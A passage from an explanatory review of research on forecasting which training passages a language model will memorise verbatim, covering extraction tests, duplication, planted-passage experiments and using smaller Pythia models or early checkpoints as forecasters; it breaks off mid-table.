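# Forecasting which training examples a language model will memorise

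## What does it mean for a model to memorise an example, and to forecast it?

A large language model is a computer program that developers fit to an enormous collection of documents so that it can predict text. It writes by predicting one small piece after another. Sometimes it reproduces a passage from those documents word for word, such as a phone number, the lyrics of a song or a paragraph from a novel. Researchers call this memorisation. It matters most when the documents include private records or copyrighted works, and nobody can observe it until the developer has already paid for the training.

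Since 2023, a small body of research has tried to forecast memorisation before training ends, or even before it starts. Researchers can predict fairly well how much a model will memorise in total, but they have been much less successful at predicting which passages it will memorise.

### How a model learns from text

Before a model can process a document, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In the training data used in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022), fifty tokens came to about 25 words. Given a sequence of tokens, called the prompt, a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software generates text by repeatedly choosing a next token and adding it to the prompt. Greedy decoding always chooses the most probable token, so a given prompt leads to the same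 continuation every time. Sampling chooses a token at random, in line with the probabilities.

Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, also called parameters: millions or billions of adjustable numbers that start out random. Training changes the weights so that the tokens which really do come next receive higher probability. The usual yardstick is the loss, which for a passage x of n tokens is

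loss(x) = −(1/n) × Σ log p(token j | all tokens before j)

where the sum runs over the tokens of the passage. If a model gives the correct token a probability of one half every time, its loss on the passage is 0.69. At a probability of 0.99 the loss falls to 0.01. Memorised passages tend to have a low loss, but so does the alphabet, and so does the standard wording of a legal notice. Low loss alone cannot settle whether a model has memorised something.

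A language model trains in gradient steps. Each step calculates how a small change in every weight would affect the loss on a batch of text, then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) documents this process for a family of models, built for research on training, that many forecasting studies use. The models range from 70 million to 12 billion weights. Each step used 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens. A full run took 143,000 steps and so covered about 300 billion of the 334 billion tokens in the Pile, the text collection on which the models trained. A Pythia model therefore trained on most passages once and some not at all, so a passage without duplicates contributed to at most one gradient step.

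The developers saved a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights, every 1,000 steps, and a few more at the very start of training. They also trained every model size on the same data in the same order, so a researcher can take one passage and check whether the small model, the large model and the half-trained large model each reproduce it.

According to *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (Zuo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), developers trained most language models with a single pass over the data until 2024, and have since begun to repeat the scarce high-quality part. The developers of the open model OLMo 3, for example, capped this repetition at four to seven passes. Repetition makes memorisation more likely, so results from Pythia may not carry over directly to models trained on repeated data.

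This first and largest stage of training is called pretraining. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing base model on a smaller dataset, often one that belongs to a particular company or hospital. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) fine-tuned their models on one million sequences of 128 tokens, less than a two-thousandth of the text used to pretrain Pythia. Both stages involve chance through the random seed, a number that determines such things as the initial weights and the order of the data.

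### When a passage counts as memorised

The most common definition of memorisation comes from Carlini and colleagues. A string is extractable with k tokens of context, or k-extractable, if it directly follows some k-token passage in the training data and the model, prompted with that passage, produces the string exactly under greedy decoding. For example, if the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model continues "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context.

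To apply the definition, researchers have to choose how long the prompt and continuation should be. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, prompted the Pythia models with 32 tokens and required the next 32 to match. They tested only the first 64 tokens of each 2,048-token sequence to save computation. Running a model over a text takes about a third as much computation as training on it, so checking the whole training set at several checkpoints would have taken more computation than training the model. Borkar and colleagues used a 50-token prompt and a 50-token continuation. They also discarded every sequence that the base model could reproduce before fine-tuning, because fine-tuning could not have caused that memorisation.

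A yes-or-no test throws away partial matches, so the forecasting paper also uses a memorisation score, the share of continuation tokens that the model gets right:

score = (1/N) × Σ 1(true token i = generated token i)

Here N is the length of the continuation, and the term inside the sum is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Suppose the training data contains the sentence "Deliveries for the north gate must arrive before nine on weekday mornings," and each word counts as one token. The first four words are the prompt, and the model has to reproduce the other eight. A model that continues "gate must arrive before noon on weekday afternoons" gets the fifth and eighth of those words wrong, and scores (1+1+1+1+0+1+1+0)/8 = 0.75.

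| Continuation after "Deliveries for the north" | Words matched | Score |
|---|---|---|
| gate must arrive before nine on weekday mornings | 8 of 8 | 1 |
| gate must arrive before noon on weekday afternoons | 6 of 8 | 0.75 |
| gate must always arrive before nine on weekday | 2 of 8 | 0.25 |

The last row shows a weakness of the score. It compares tokens position by position, so one inserted word misaligns everything after it, although a human reader would call that continuation the better copy. Only a score of 1 counts as memorised, a cut-off that has some empirical support. Biderman and colleagues had expected steadily fewer sequences at higher scores, as would happen if a model had the same chance of getting each further token right. In the largest Pythia models they instead found a sharp spike at exactly 1, which suggests that many of these sequences would go on matching well past the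 32nd token.

Measured memorisation still depends heavily on the lengths of the prompt and continuation. Longer prompts uncover more memorised text. On a sample that deliberately over-represented repeated text, Carlini and colleagues found that a model with 6 billion weights reproduced 33% of sequences after 50 tokens of prompt and 65% after 450. A short continuation can overstate memorisation, because a capable model can guess a few words it has never seen. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* by testing OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 similar passages written after its training ended. With ten-token continuations, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the unseen ones. With 50-token continuations, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%. So most long matches reflect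 memorisation, while a ten-token match is weak evidence by itself.

A failed test is even weaker evidence, because a model may encode a passage and yet not produce it from the particular prompt a researcher tried. Cooper and colleagues therefore separate memorisation, which is what the weights encode, from extraction, which is reproducing that content in the model's output. Some audits now compute the probability that the model will produce a passage instead of checking a single greedy output. A forecast predicts the result of one stated test, so two studies that use different prompt lengths are forecasting slightly different things.

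### Counterfactual memorisation and membership inference

Verbatim tests pick up a great deal of text that nobody minds a model knowing, such as licence notices and famous quotations. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, proposed a measure that filters it out by asking how much better a model does on x because x was in its training data:

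mem(x) = (average accuracy on x of models trained with x) − (average accuracy on x of models trained without x)

Accuracy here means the share of tokens in x that the model predicts correctly from the tokens before them. To estimate the two averages, they trained 400 small models per dataset, each on a random quarter of the documents. A news item written in capitals scored 0.65. Two nearly identical articles about stock options scored about 0.036, because models that hadn't been trained on one of them had learned the template from similar articles. The measure comes close to what people mean by memorising a particular document, but it requires hundreds of training runs, which rules it out for large models.

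A membership inference attack instead tries to determine whether a given record was in the training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, trained a second model to recognise how a target model's predictions differ between records it trained on and records it did not. One of their datasets consisted of hospital discharge records, where membership alone reveals that someone was a patient. An example can be easy to detect in this way without being extractable. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, found no correlation between extraction and the success of such attacks. A forecast of verbatim memorisation therefore does not cover every kind of privacy leak.

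### The forecasting problem

In their 2023 forecasting paper, Biderman and colleagues pictured an engineer who is about to train a model with billions of weights on a dataset that contains a small subset the model ought not to memorise. The engineer wants to know whether the finished model will memorise that subset, and wants to find out cheaply. A standard approximation puts the cost of training at

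C = 6 × (number of weights) × (number of tokens)

which for the 12-billion-weight Pythia model comes to about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations. Training the model and then testing it answers the question perfectly, but too late to save the money. A 1.4-billion-weight model trained on the same text costs about 12% as much, and a run of the large model stopped a fifth of the way through costs 20%. Biderman and colleagues asked whether what such a cheap model memorises predicts what the full model will memorise.

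In its general form, the problem is to predict which specific sequences a large model will memorise from a dataset in a fixed order, without training that model. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) state it this way and list it among the field's open problems in *Position*, a paper on what a scientific theory of AI training would have to achieve. Fixing the order narrows the question by removing one source of chance, but others remain, such as the random starting weights.

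Their paper contrasts this with pretraining loss, which developers can already predict reasonably well from a model's size and computing budget. The overall rate of memorisation is more predictable, like loss. Within one family of models, Carlini and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in size raised the extractable share of their test sample by 19 percentage points, with an almost perfect log-linear fit. The share also rose steadily with the number of copies of a passage and the length of the prompt. The pattern was less regular across families, so a developer can extrapolate with most confidence from smaller versions of the same model.

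Even with an accurate rate, however, an engineer cannot tell which passages the model will memorise. If a model will memorise 1% of a billion passages, ten million are at risk, and the engineer still does not know whether a particular patient's letter is among them. Two models could have the same rate and memorise entirely different passages.

### Who needs the forecast

Forecasting memorisation is useful to anyone who trains on text that must not resurface. For personal and confidential data, the need is most immediate in fine-tuning. Borkar and colleagues point out that fine-tuning datasets are often private and proprietary, and usually small and wholly under the developer's control. A company that knows in advance which of its emails a model will memorise can read those emails and remove some. Developers have less opportunity to do this in pretraining, and one who discovers the problem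 afterwards may have to discard a model that otherwise works.

Copyright holders, and developers who train on their text, have a newer reason to care which examples a model memorises. In *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) count more than one hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI and copyright. Most concern training, but courts have begun to ask whether a model is itself a copy of works it trained on. In November 2025 a court in Munich found that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of copyrighted song lyrics. An English court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy. No American court has yet decided the point. Lemley and Cooper expect that American courts will treat a model as containing a work only if someone can extract that work without much difficulty. If they are right, a developer's liability could depend on which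 specific books and songs the model reproduces, and the overall percentage of text it memorises would be of little help in court.

### Scoring a forecast

Because memorisation is rare, accuracy is a poor way to grade a forecast. Borkar and colleagues found base rates (the share of examples that the model memorised) from 0.015% on a sample of web pages to 4.6% on a collection of company emails. At 0.015%, a model memorises 150 sequences out of a million. A forecast that it will memorise nothing would be correct for 99.985% of the sequences but useless, because it would identify none of the 150.

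Researchers instead use precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged examples that the target model memorises. Recall is the share of the target model's memorised examples that the forecast flags. Suppose a forecast flags 10,000 of the million sequences, including 140 of the 150 memorised ones. Its recall is 140/150, or 93%. Its precision is only 140/10,000, or 1.4%, though that is still about 93 times better than picking sequences at random. When a smaller model serves as the forecaster, the sequences it memorises are the flagged ones.

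Many forecasts rank examples from most to least risky instead of flagging a fixed set. The AUC (area under the curve) of such a ranking is the chance that a randomly chosen memorised example ranks above a randomly chosen non-memorised one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, it can be compared between datasets with very different base rates, but it can also make a forecast look more useful than it is. With an AUC of 0.99 on the million sequences above, the average memorised example still has about 10,000 non-memorised ones ranked ahead of it.

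To better reflect practice, Borkar and colleagues also report recall and precision for a reviewer who can inspect only part of the data, such as the riskiest 1%. Interpreting these numbers requires the base rate. If a model memorises 4% of a dataset, a reviewer who inspects 1% of it can find at most a quarter of the memorised examples, however good the ranking.

### Which mistake costs more

For an engineer deciding whether to go ahead with a large training run, a miss is much worse than a false alarm. A false alarm means discarding a cheap trial model that could have been trained into the final one, while a miss means paying for the full run and ending up with a model that may leak sensitive records. Biderman and colleagues therefore put recall first and accept low precision, but their own cheap models fell short on recall. The same reasoning applies to cleaning a fine-tuning dataset. In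 the example above, deleting all 10,000 flagged sequences removes 1% of the data and protects 140 records, which is worthwhile if the other 9,860 are ordinary web pages.

The trade-off gets worse when the flagged examples are hard to replace, as they might be in a small archive of case notes on a rare disease, or when a lawyer has to read every flagged document before anyone can delete it. At a precision of 1.4%, the lawyer would read about 70 documents for each one the model would memorise.

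For claims about a model that already exists, the preference reverses. Saying that a model has memorised a given book is an accusation, and Cooper and colleagues report that researchers would rather miss real cases than make false claims. They add that parties to lawsuits now frequently cite scientific papers on memorisation. An expert witness who mistakes ordinary predictability for memorisation can do harm that a later correction won't undo, so researchers strictly limit false positives and accept that they will miss much of what the model has memorised.

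## Which properties of a text make it likely to be memorised?

The number of copies of a text in the training data is the most useful predictor of memorisation that researchers can measure before training. A model is far more likely to reproduce a passage word for word if the passage appears hundreds of times than if it appears once. Templates, near-copies and unusual words also matter, but there is less evidence about them, especially for the rare passages where a leak could do the most harm.

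### Counting copies

Text collected from the web contains more repetition than its collectors intend. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) searched four widely used datasets for duplicates. One of them, C4, holds 360 million web documents. Its makers had already removed repeated paragraphs, but it still contained one 61-word sentence about wedding decorations 61,036 times.

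Lee and colleagues built two tools. The first lists every position in the dataset in alphabetical order of the text that starts there, which puts two copies of the same string side by side, and flags any match of at least 50 tokens. It flagged 7.2% of the tokens in C4 and 19.4% of those in RealNews, a collection of news articles. The second tool looks for near-copies. It compares the sets of five-token phrases, A and B, in two documents:

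overlap = (phrases in both A and B) / (phrases in either A or B)

Pairs with a high overlap count as near-copies if an edit-by-edit comparison also finds them more than 80% alike.

They then trained models with 1.5 billion weights on the original C4 and on a cleaned version from each tool, and had each model generate 100,000 passages without a prompt. After one pass over the data, 1.9% of the tokens generated by the model trained on the original C4 belonged to a run of 50 or more copied from the training data. The figures for the models trained on the cleaned versions were 0.14% and 0.19%. Cleaning did not make the models worse at predicting new text.

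That experiment compared whole datasets, so it could not show how the risk grows with each extra copy. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, measured how often models regenerated each 100-character string of their training data, sorted by its number of copies. Models regenerated a string with ten copies about 1,000 times as often as a string with one, so the rate grew roughly with the cube of the number of copies. They almost never regenerated strings with a single copy. Doubling the number of passes over the data roughly tripled regeneration at every level of duplication, which matters more now that developers train on their best data more than once.

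Kandpal and colleagues gave their models no prompt, as an attacker with no particular target might. Carlini and colleagues prompted theirs with the training text itself and tested 1,000 sequences at each of many levels of duplication, from 2 copies to about 900. The share of sequences they could extract rose with the logarithm of the number of copies. With a 150-token prompt, a model with 2.7 billion weights reproduced 53.6% of the sequences that had 100 copies.

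Carlini and colleagues also compared a model trained on the original C4 with one trained on a version with exact-match duplicates removed. Among sequences with fewer than 35 copies in the original, the first model reproduced 3.6% and the second 1.2%. Removing duplicates did not help for sequences with more than about 100 copies, and they suspect that the deduplication tool missed many near-copies of these.

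Model families can differ greatly in how much text they memorise. The 66-billion-weight version of OPT, a family trained on a cleaned dataset that only partly overlaps with the Pile, reproduced a smaller share of the Pile than a 125-million-weight model from another family. A developer can therefore use copy counts to rank passages by how likely they are to be memorised, but not to estimate the probability for each passage.

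### Planting passages on purpose

Web text that appears 500 times, such as software licences, Bible verses and website menus, differs from text that appears once in ways that might also make it easier to memorise. To separate the effect of repetition from the effect of the wording, researchers have to add passages to the training data themselves.

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, took partly trained Pythia models and continued their training in two versions, one on the original data alone and the other on the same data with new passages inserted at a fixed rate. The passages came from documents published after the Pile's cut-off date, so the models could not have trained on them already.

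Their first question was whether a model can memorise a passage after one appearance. They looked at sequences that a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights had memorised. Of these, 94% appeared at least once per five million training sequences, or about 20 times in the whole collection. They read the remaining 6% by hand:

- 54% followed a template, and the parts that varied were usually already in the prompt.
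- 21% were variants of common text with different spacing, punctuation or wording.
- 17% continued a pattern, such as a numbered list.
- 8% combined common phrases by a rule that the prompt made clear.

Huang and colleagues conclude that memorisation from a single appearance is probably an illusion. In the apparent cases, either the count left out other copies of the passage, or a checkpoint from before the passage appeared could already produce it.

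They also tested directly whether a model can memorise a passage from one appearance, by planting a passage in one training batch and following the model for 200 steps. The 6.9-billion-weight model reproduced at most about 12 tokens in a row. The conditions favoured memorisation, since the learning rate was about twice the normal one and the batch held only 128 sequences. Pythia's real batches held 1,024, which would have diluted the passage further. The test covered only fairly small models, so it cannot rule out memorisation from one appearance in models many times larger.

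They also found that how memorable a passage is depends partly on the model, which complicates any forecast from the text alone. With the passages and the number of repetitions held fixed, later checkpoints memorised longer stretches than earlier ones, because a model that already predicts language well has less left to learn about each passage.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, biographies, chat logs and test questions into the data for complete training runs. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. They removed any matching text from the original data, then inserted each item 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, chosen at random. Because the number of copies was random, the effect of an extra copy can be measured directly.

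When passages were repeated the same number of times, the 8-billion-weight model trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less than the one trained on 100 billion. Memorisation therefore depends on how often a passage appears relative to the size of the whole dataset, so a developer can lower the risk by adding other text. Models with 8 billion weights memorised passages after fewer copies than models with 1 billion.

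Wei and colleagues also varied when the copies appeared in training. When every copy fell in the first quarter, the finished model did not memorise the text. When every copy fell in the last quarter, it memorised more than a model that received the copies throughout training. The Pythia paper had found that a sequence's position in the training order made no difference. The results probably differ because copies of a repeated passage in ordinary data are scattered over the whole run, so no single position matters much.

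The number of copies needed to detect memorisation also depends on the test. For Wikipedia passages in the 8-billion-weight model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies measurably lowered the loss, but a test of exact continuation showed no difference until 16 copies.

The most detailed evidence on repetition in fine-tuning comes from Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They fine-tuned four models of 1 to 2 billion weights on data that included 800 planted records, each ending in an email address or phone number. Each record appeared 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times in the data, and training made three passes, so even a record with one copy came up three times. They then prompted each model with the text that came before the address or number and checked whether the model produced the address or number.

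| Model | 5 copies | 10 copies | 20 copies | 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 16.4% | 64.4% | 94.7% | close to 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B | near zero | near zero | 7.7% | 61.7% |
| VaultGemma-1B | near zero | near zero | 6.3% | 45.8% |

The fourth model, Gemma-2-2B, leaked fastest, with 46.9% extraction at five copies and 88.1% at ten. VaultGemma leaked slowest, possibly because it was pretrained with differential privacy, although Gemma-3-1B leaked almost as slowly without it.

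Each level of repetition used different records, so some groups might have held records that were easier to memorise. Noor and colleagues checked this on Gemma-2-2B by planting the same 50 records at five levels of repetition. Extraction rose from 0% at one copy to 36% at five, 90% at ten and 98% at fifty. Since the records were the same at every level, repetition itself caused the increase. In real fine-tuning data, the relevant count may also include copies from pretraining, an overlap that Borkar and colleagues measured.

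### Templates, near-copies, rare words and length

Some text is so predictable that a model can produce it without having trained on it. Carlini and colleagues gave their test prompts from the Pile to GPT-2, a model trained on a different dataset. It completed about 6% of them correctly, compared with 40% for a model of similar size trained on the Pile. The sequences GPT-2 completed correctly were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. A verbatim test counts such text as memorised if the model reproduces it and it appears in the training data.

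*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) compared the sequences that Pythia models memorise with a random 3% of the Pile. It used two rules to detect templates. One finds text that repeats a short unit, and the other finds text that counts upward, such as "28-63, 28-64, 28-65".

They also measured compressibility with Huffman coding, which gives frequent symbols short codes and so shortens repetitive text. Compressibility can explain why sequences with more copies are sometimes harder to extract. In T5, a family of models that fills gaps in text, Carlini and colleagues found that sequences with 138 to 158 copies, which were mainly whitespace, were easier to extract than sequences with 159 to 196.

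Counting only exact duplicates causes the opposite error with near-copies, making common text look rare. Lee and colleagues found travel advertisements in C4 that differed only in the cities, the dates and the number of flights a week. A model trained on hundreds of such pages learns the shared wording, but a search for exact duplicates counts each page as unique. Much of the near-duplicated text in C4 and Wikipedia was computer-generated in this way.

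Researchers disagree about whether rare words make a passage more likely to be memorised. One hypothesis is that an unusual word acts as a label that helps the model recall the passage around it. But Prashanth and colleagues found that passages with few copies were more likely to be memorised if they contained no rare tokens. Huang and colleagues tested the idea by shuffling the tokens of their planted passages, which kept the vocabulary but destroyed the sense. In five of the six checkpoints they compared, the models memorised longer stretches of the original text than of the shuffled text. However, work on machine translation links rare tokens to higher counterfactual memorisation, which is the gain in accuracy on an example from having trained on it.

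The two findings can both be true because a model at first predicts strange text far worse, so one exposure can improve its predictions a great deal and still leave them short of an exact copy. Huang and colleagues saw a similar pattern, with the loss falling faster on the shuffled passages that the models memorised than on the originals. Rare words should therefore lower the predicted risk of verbatim memorisation, but they might raise the predicted risk of membership inference.

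The length of a passage matters mainly because of how memorisation is tested. A longer target gives the model more chances to make a mistake, and Kandpal and colleagues found fewer matches when they required longer ones. The number of copies in the training data had nearly the same steep effect at every length they tried.

Pythia models memorised a larger share of computer code than of ordinary prose, even among passages with few copies and no obvious template. Prashanth and colleagues do not identify which feature of code is responsible.

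### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

Prashanth and colleagues combined these properties into three categories, named after ways people remember. Recitation covers sequences with at least six copies in the training data. Reconstruction covers sequences that match one of the two template rules. Recollection covers everything else. The counts below are for the smallest and largest Pythia models, trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile.

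| Category | Memorised by the 70-million-weight model | Memorised by the 12-billion-weight model | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recitation | 362,550 | 1,566,369 | 4.3 times |
| Reconstruction | 30,430 | 55,114 | 1.8 times |
| Recollection | 18,468 | 249,733 | 13.5 times |

In the largest model, these counts give about 84% recitation, 3% reconstruction and 13% recollection. The percentages printed beside the counts in the paper differ by up to two points. Even after deduplication, repeated text accounts for most of what the model memorised. Small models handle templates almost as well as large ones. Recollection, the category Prashanth and colleagues consider most relevant to personal information, grows fastest.

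To test whether the categories help with prediction, they fitted logistic regressions, which turn a weighted sum of a passage's properties into a probability:

p(memorised) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Here the x's are properties such as copies, token frequencies and compressibility, and the fitting procedure chooses the weights w and the constant b. One version used a single formula for all text, and another used a separate formula for each category. For a fair comparison, an automatic search was also used to find the best way to divide the data into three groups. It split the data by compressibility, then by the number of copies.

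The predictor that used the three intuitive categories was more accurate and better calibrated than both alternatives, except on recollection, where its precision was low. It was therefore weakest on the text that matters most for privacy.

The predictor's inputs include perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss and measures how badly the model predicts the text. Low perplexity on the continuation was a strong sign of memorisation in every category, but a developer can only measure it once some model exists, so the score is not a forecast from the text alone.

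The weights also suggest that copies beyond the fifth hardly matter, which contradicts the steady rise in memorisation that Carlini and colleagues found up to hundreds of copies. The form of the regression may explain the discrepancy, because copy counts run from one to many thousands, and a formula that adds up raw counts can easily miss an effect that grows with their logarithm.

The boundaries between the categories are also open to dispute. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) trained neural networks to classify memorised sequences under various groupings. The score was 80.2 for a grouping that merged reconstruction with recollection, and 63.3 for one that kept recitation, reconstruction and recollection apart. Both groupings also had a class for non-memorised text, and three classes are easier to tell apart than four, so the gap overstates the problem. The result still fits what Huang and colleagues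 saw when they read the rare sequences, many of which were templates that simple rules miss.

### Why a learner might need to memorise single examples

Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that an accurate learner sometimes has to memorise examples that appear only once, so memorisation may not be only a side effect of repetition in untidy data. The argument concerns classification, in which a model gives each input a label, such as "bird" for a photograph. A learner has memorised an example's label if it predicts the label correctly after training on the full dataset, but would probably get it wrong if that example were left out of training.

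A class such as "bird" contains many kinds of example, including different species photographed close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few kinds are common and many are rare, a pattern statisticians call a long tail. A dataset will therefore contain many kinds exactly once. When the label of such a kind can't be inferred from the rest of the data, the learner can get it right only by memorising that single example.

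When a kind of example appears only once in the training data, memorising its label is useful only if that kind turns up again. It probably will if it makes up about 1/n of all cases, where n is the number of training examples, but some kinds never recur. The learner cannot distinguish the two from a single example, so to avoid missing the useful labels it has to memorise the useless ones too, including some that are wrong.

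Feldman proved a lower limit on the cost of refusing to do so:

extra error ≥ τ × (expected number of once-seen examples that the learner gets wrong)

The quantity τ is the expected frequency of a kind, given that it appeared exactly once in the data. Feldman considered a case with 50,000 examples and 50,000 kinds, in which the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i. There τ is about 0.47/n, where n is the number of examples, and about 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind. A learner that guesses the labels of these examples from ten equally common labels gets nine in ten wrong. Its accuracy is therefore about 0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47, or 7 percentage points, lower than that of the best possible learner, which has an error rate of about 15%.

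Experiments on image classification support the theory. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first attempt to test it on language tasks. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) counts the language evidence as further support, but notes that it is unclear how far the theoretical results extend to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the theory by suggesting that memorising rare examples also helps a model combine rare features.

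Feldman's theory fits verbatim memorisation in language models poorly. It predicts that a good learner will memorise examples that appear once, but about 84% of what the largest Pythia model memorised had at least six copies. Huang and colleagues write that the texts language models memorise are "neither long-tail nor noisy". Feldman's argument requires only that a model learn a rare fact, which it can do without storing the sentence that stated it.

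Some of the Hubble results do look like what Feldman described. Models trained on 100 billion tokens answered questions from three test sets more accurately when the training data included a single planted copy, but they needed many more copies to reproduce planted passages exactly.

Feldman's theory assumes that memorising an example helps a model with others of its kind, but results from the Hubble models cast doubt on this. On WinoGrande, a test built from pairs of nearly identical sentences, the models did worse on the partners of planted sentences than on sentences unrelated to anything planted. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect any good model to remember some rare examples, but little help in forecasting which passages it will repeat word for word.

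### Repeated passages that escape, and rare ones that do not

Models fail to reproduce many heavily repeated passages. The 2.7-billion-weight model reproduced only 53.6% of sequences with 100 copies. Carlini and colleagues looked at sequences that appeared thousands of times but that a 6-billion-weight model did not reproduce verbatim. Many of the model's continuations differed from the original only in unimportant characters. Some apparent failures of the forecast therefore occur because the test requires an exact match, and a copyright holder might regard such a near-miss as a copy.

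A model that reproduces a rare passage may not have learned it from its few exposures to that passage alone. The infrequent sequences that the 6-billion-weight model memorised tended to be easy to complete. Many of the passages in the recollection category are legal or biblical text, which exists in many slightly different versions. Prashanth and colleagues suggest that the model has learned the small differences between versions. This would be real memorisation, but it would depend on the repeated text around those differences. No one has established how many of the 249,733 recollected sequences are unusual texts that the model learned from a few exposures.

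Memorisation can also vary within a document. In the biographies that Wei and colleagues planted, models memorised occupations, email addresses and identification codes differently from other details. A single forecast based on properties of the whole document would miss these differences, which a reviewer concerned about email addresses needs to know about.

The planted records of Noor and colleagues allow a rough comparison between counting copies and inspecting the model. For LLaMA-3.2-1B, scores based on the fine-tuned model's loss separated extracted records from the rest with an AUC of about 0.70. The published extraction rates imply that ranking records by number of copies alone would reach roughly 0.96. Counting takes little compute and can be done before training, so it is a strong baseline for more elaborate forecasts.

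The number of copies cannot predict which records a model will memorise when every record has the same number. LLaMA-3.2-1B reproduced 64% of the addresses and phone numbers that had ten copies each. The wording of each record may explain part of the difference, and the rest may come from chance in training, such as when a record's ten copies appeared during the run.

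## Can a smaller model or an unfinished run show what the full model will memorise?

A trial run that uses little compute might distinguish between passages that copy counts cannot, because the trial model trains on the same wording in the same order as the full one. Biderman and colleagues tried to forecast what the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model would memorise, using smaller Pythia models trained to the end and checkpoints of the large model itself. If a trial model reproduced a sequence, the full model usually did too. But trials that used less than a sixth of the full run's compute missed between 45% and 80% of the sequences that the full model memorised.

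### Smaller models as forecasters

The test required a family of models with public training data, a fixed data order and saved checkpoints. Pythia was the only suitable family available at the time. The GPT-Neo models were trained on slightly different data from one another, Cerebras-GPT had no checkpoints from partway through training, and some sizes of BLOOM had only three.

Biderman and colleagues gave each finished model 32 tokens from a training sequence and tested whether it reproduced the next 32 exactly. If a smaller model passed on a sequence, they predicted that the 12-billion-weight model would pass on it too. The large model memorised 1.62% of its training sequences, about 2.4 million out of 146 million.

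| Smaller model (weights) | Cost, as a share of the full run | Precision | Recall | Sequences memorised, relative to the large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.6% | 0.956 | 0.197 | 0.21 |
| 160 million | 1.3% | 0.948 | 0.289 | 0.30 |
| 410 million | 3.4% | 0.940 | 0.401 | 0.43 |
| 1 billion | 8.3% | 0.931 | 0.512 | 0.55 |
| 1.4 billion | 11.7% | 0.926 | 0.554 | 0.60 |
| 2.8 billion | 23.3% | 0.909 | 0.658 | 0.72 |
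| 6.9 billion | 57.5% | 0.884 | 0.795 | 0.90 |

The last column is recall divided by precision. Both measures start from the number of sequences that the two models have in common, so that number cancels:

recall / precision = (common / large) / (common / small) = small / large

Here "small" and "large" are the numbers of sequences each model memorises. For the 70-million-weight model, the result is 0.197 / 0.956, or about 0.21.

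This ratio limits recall. A model that memorises 21% as many sequences as the target can flag at most 21% of the sequences the target memorises, even if every flag is correct. The 70-million-weight model flagged 19.7% of the large model's memorised sequences and missed 80.3%. Of those 80.3 points, 79.4 arise because the large model memorises far more sequences, and only 0.9 come from flagging the wrong ones.

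The 6.9-billion-weight model missed 20.5%. Growth accounts for 10.1 points of this, and the other 10.4 arise because the two models, though close in size, memorised partly different sequences. Growth is fairly predictable, so a developer can allow for it by flagging more sequences than the small model reproduces. Differences in what two similar models memorise are harder to allow for, and some may be due to chance.

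If a small model fails to reproduce a particular record, that is only weak evidence that the large model won't memorise it. The large model memorises about 16,200 of a million sequences. The 70-million-weight model fails to reproduce about 997,000 of the million, but the large model memorises some 13,000 of those. The small model's failure to reproduce a record therefore lowers the chance that the large model memorises it only from 1.62% to 1.3%. The same result from the 6.9-billion-weight model lowers the chance to 0.34%, but training that model takes more than half the compute of the full run.

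A small model's forecast is probably weakest for the text that matters most for privacy. In Prashanth and colleagues' counts, the smallest deduplicated Pythia model memorised only 7.4% as many recollected sequences as the largest, so it could have predicted at most 7.4% of the largest model's. For text with at least six copies, the limit is 23%.

Biderman and colleagues checked whether their results depended on the details of the test. When they required twice as many tokens to match, recall fell from 0.197 to 0.140 for the smallest model and from 0.795 to 0.775 for the model with 6.9 billion weights, while precision barely changed. For the models trained on deduplicated data, recall was slightly higher, at 0.218 and 0.807.

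### Stopping the large model early

A checkpoint shares its starting weights and history with the finished model, so it might forecast better than a separate small model. Biderman and colleagues compared six checkpoints of the 12-billion-weight model with the finished version. They tested only the first 23 million sequences, because the earliest checkpoint had trained on only those.

| Sequences trained on | Cost, as a share of the full run | Precision | Recall | Sequences memorised, relative to the finished model |
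|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 million | 16% | 0.918 | 0.500 | 0.54 |
| 44 million | 30% | 0.915 | 0.575 | 0.63 |
| 65 million | 45% | 0.913 | 0.641 | 0.70 |
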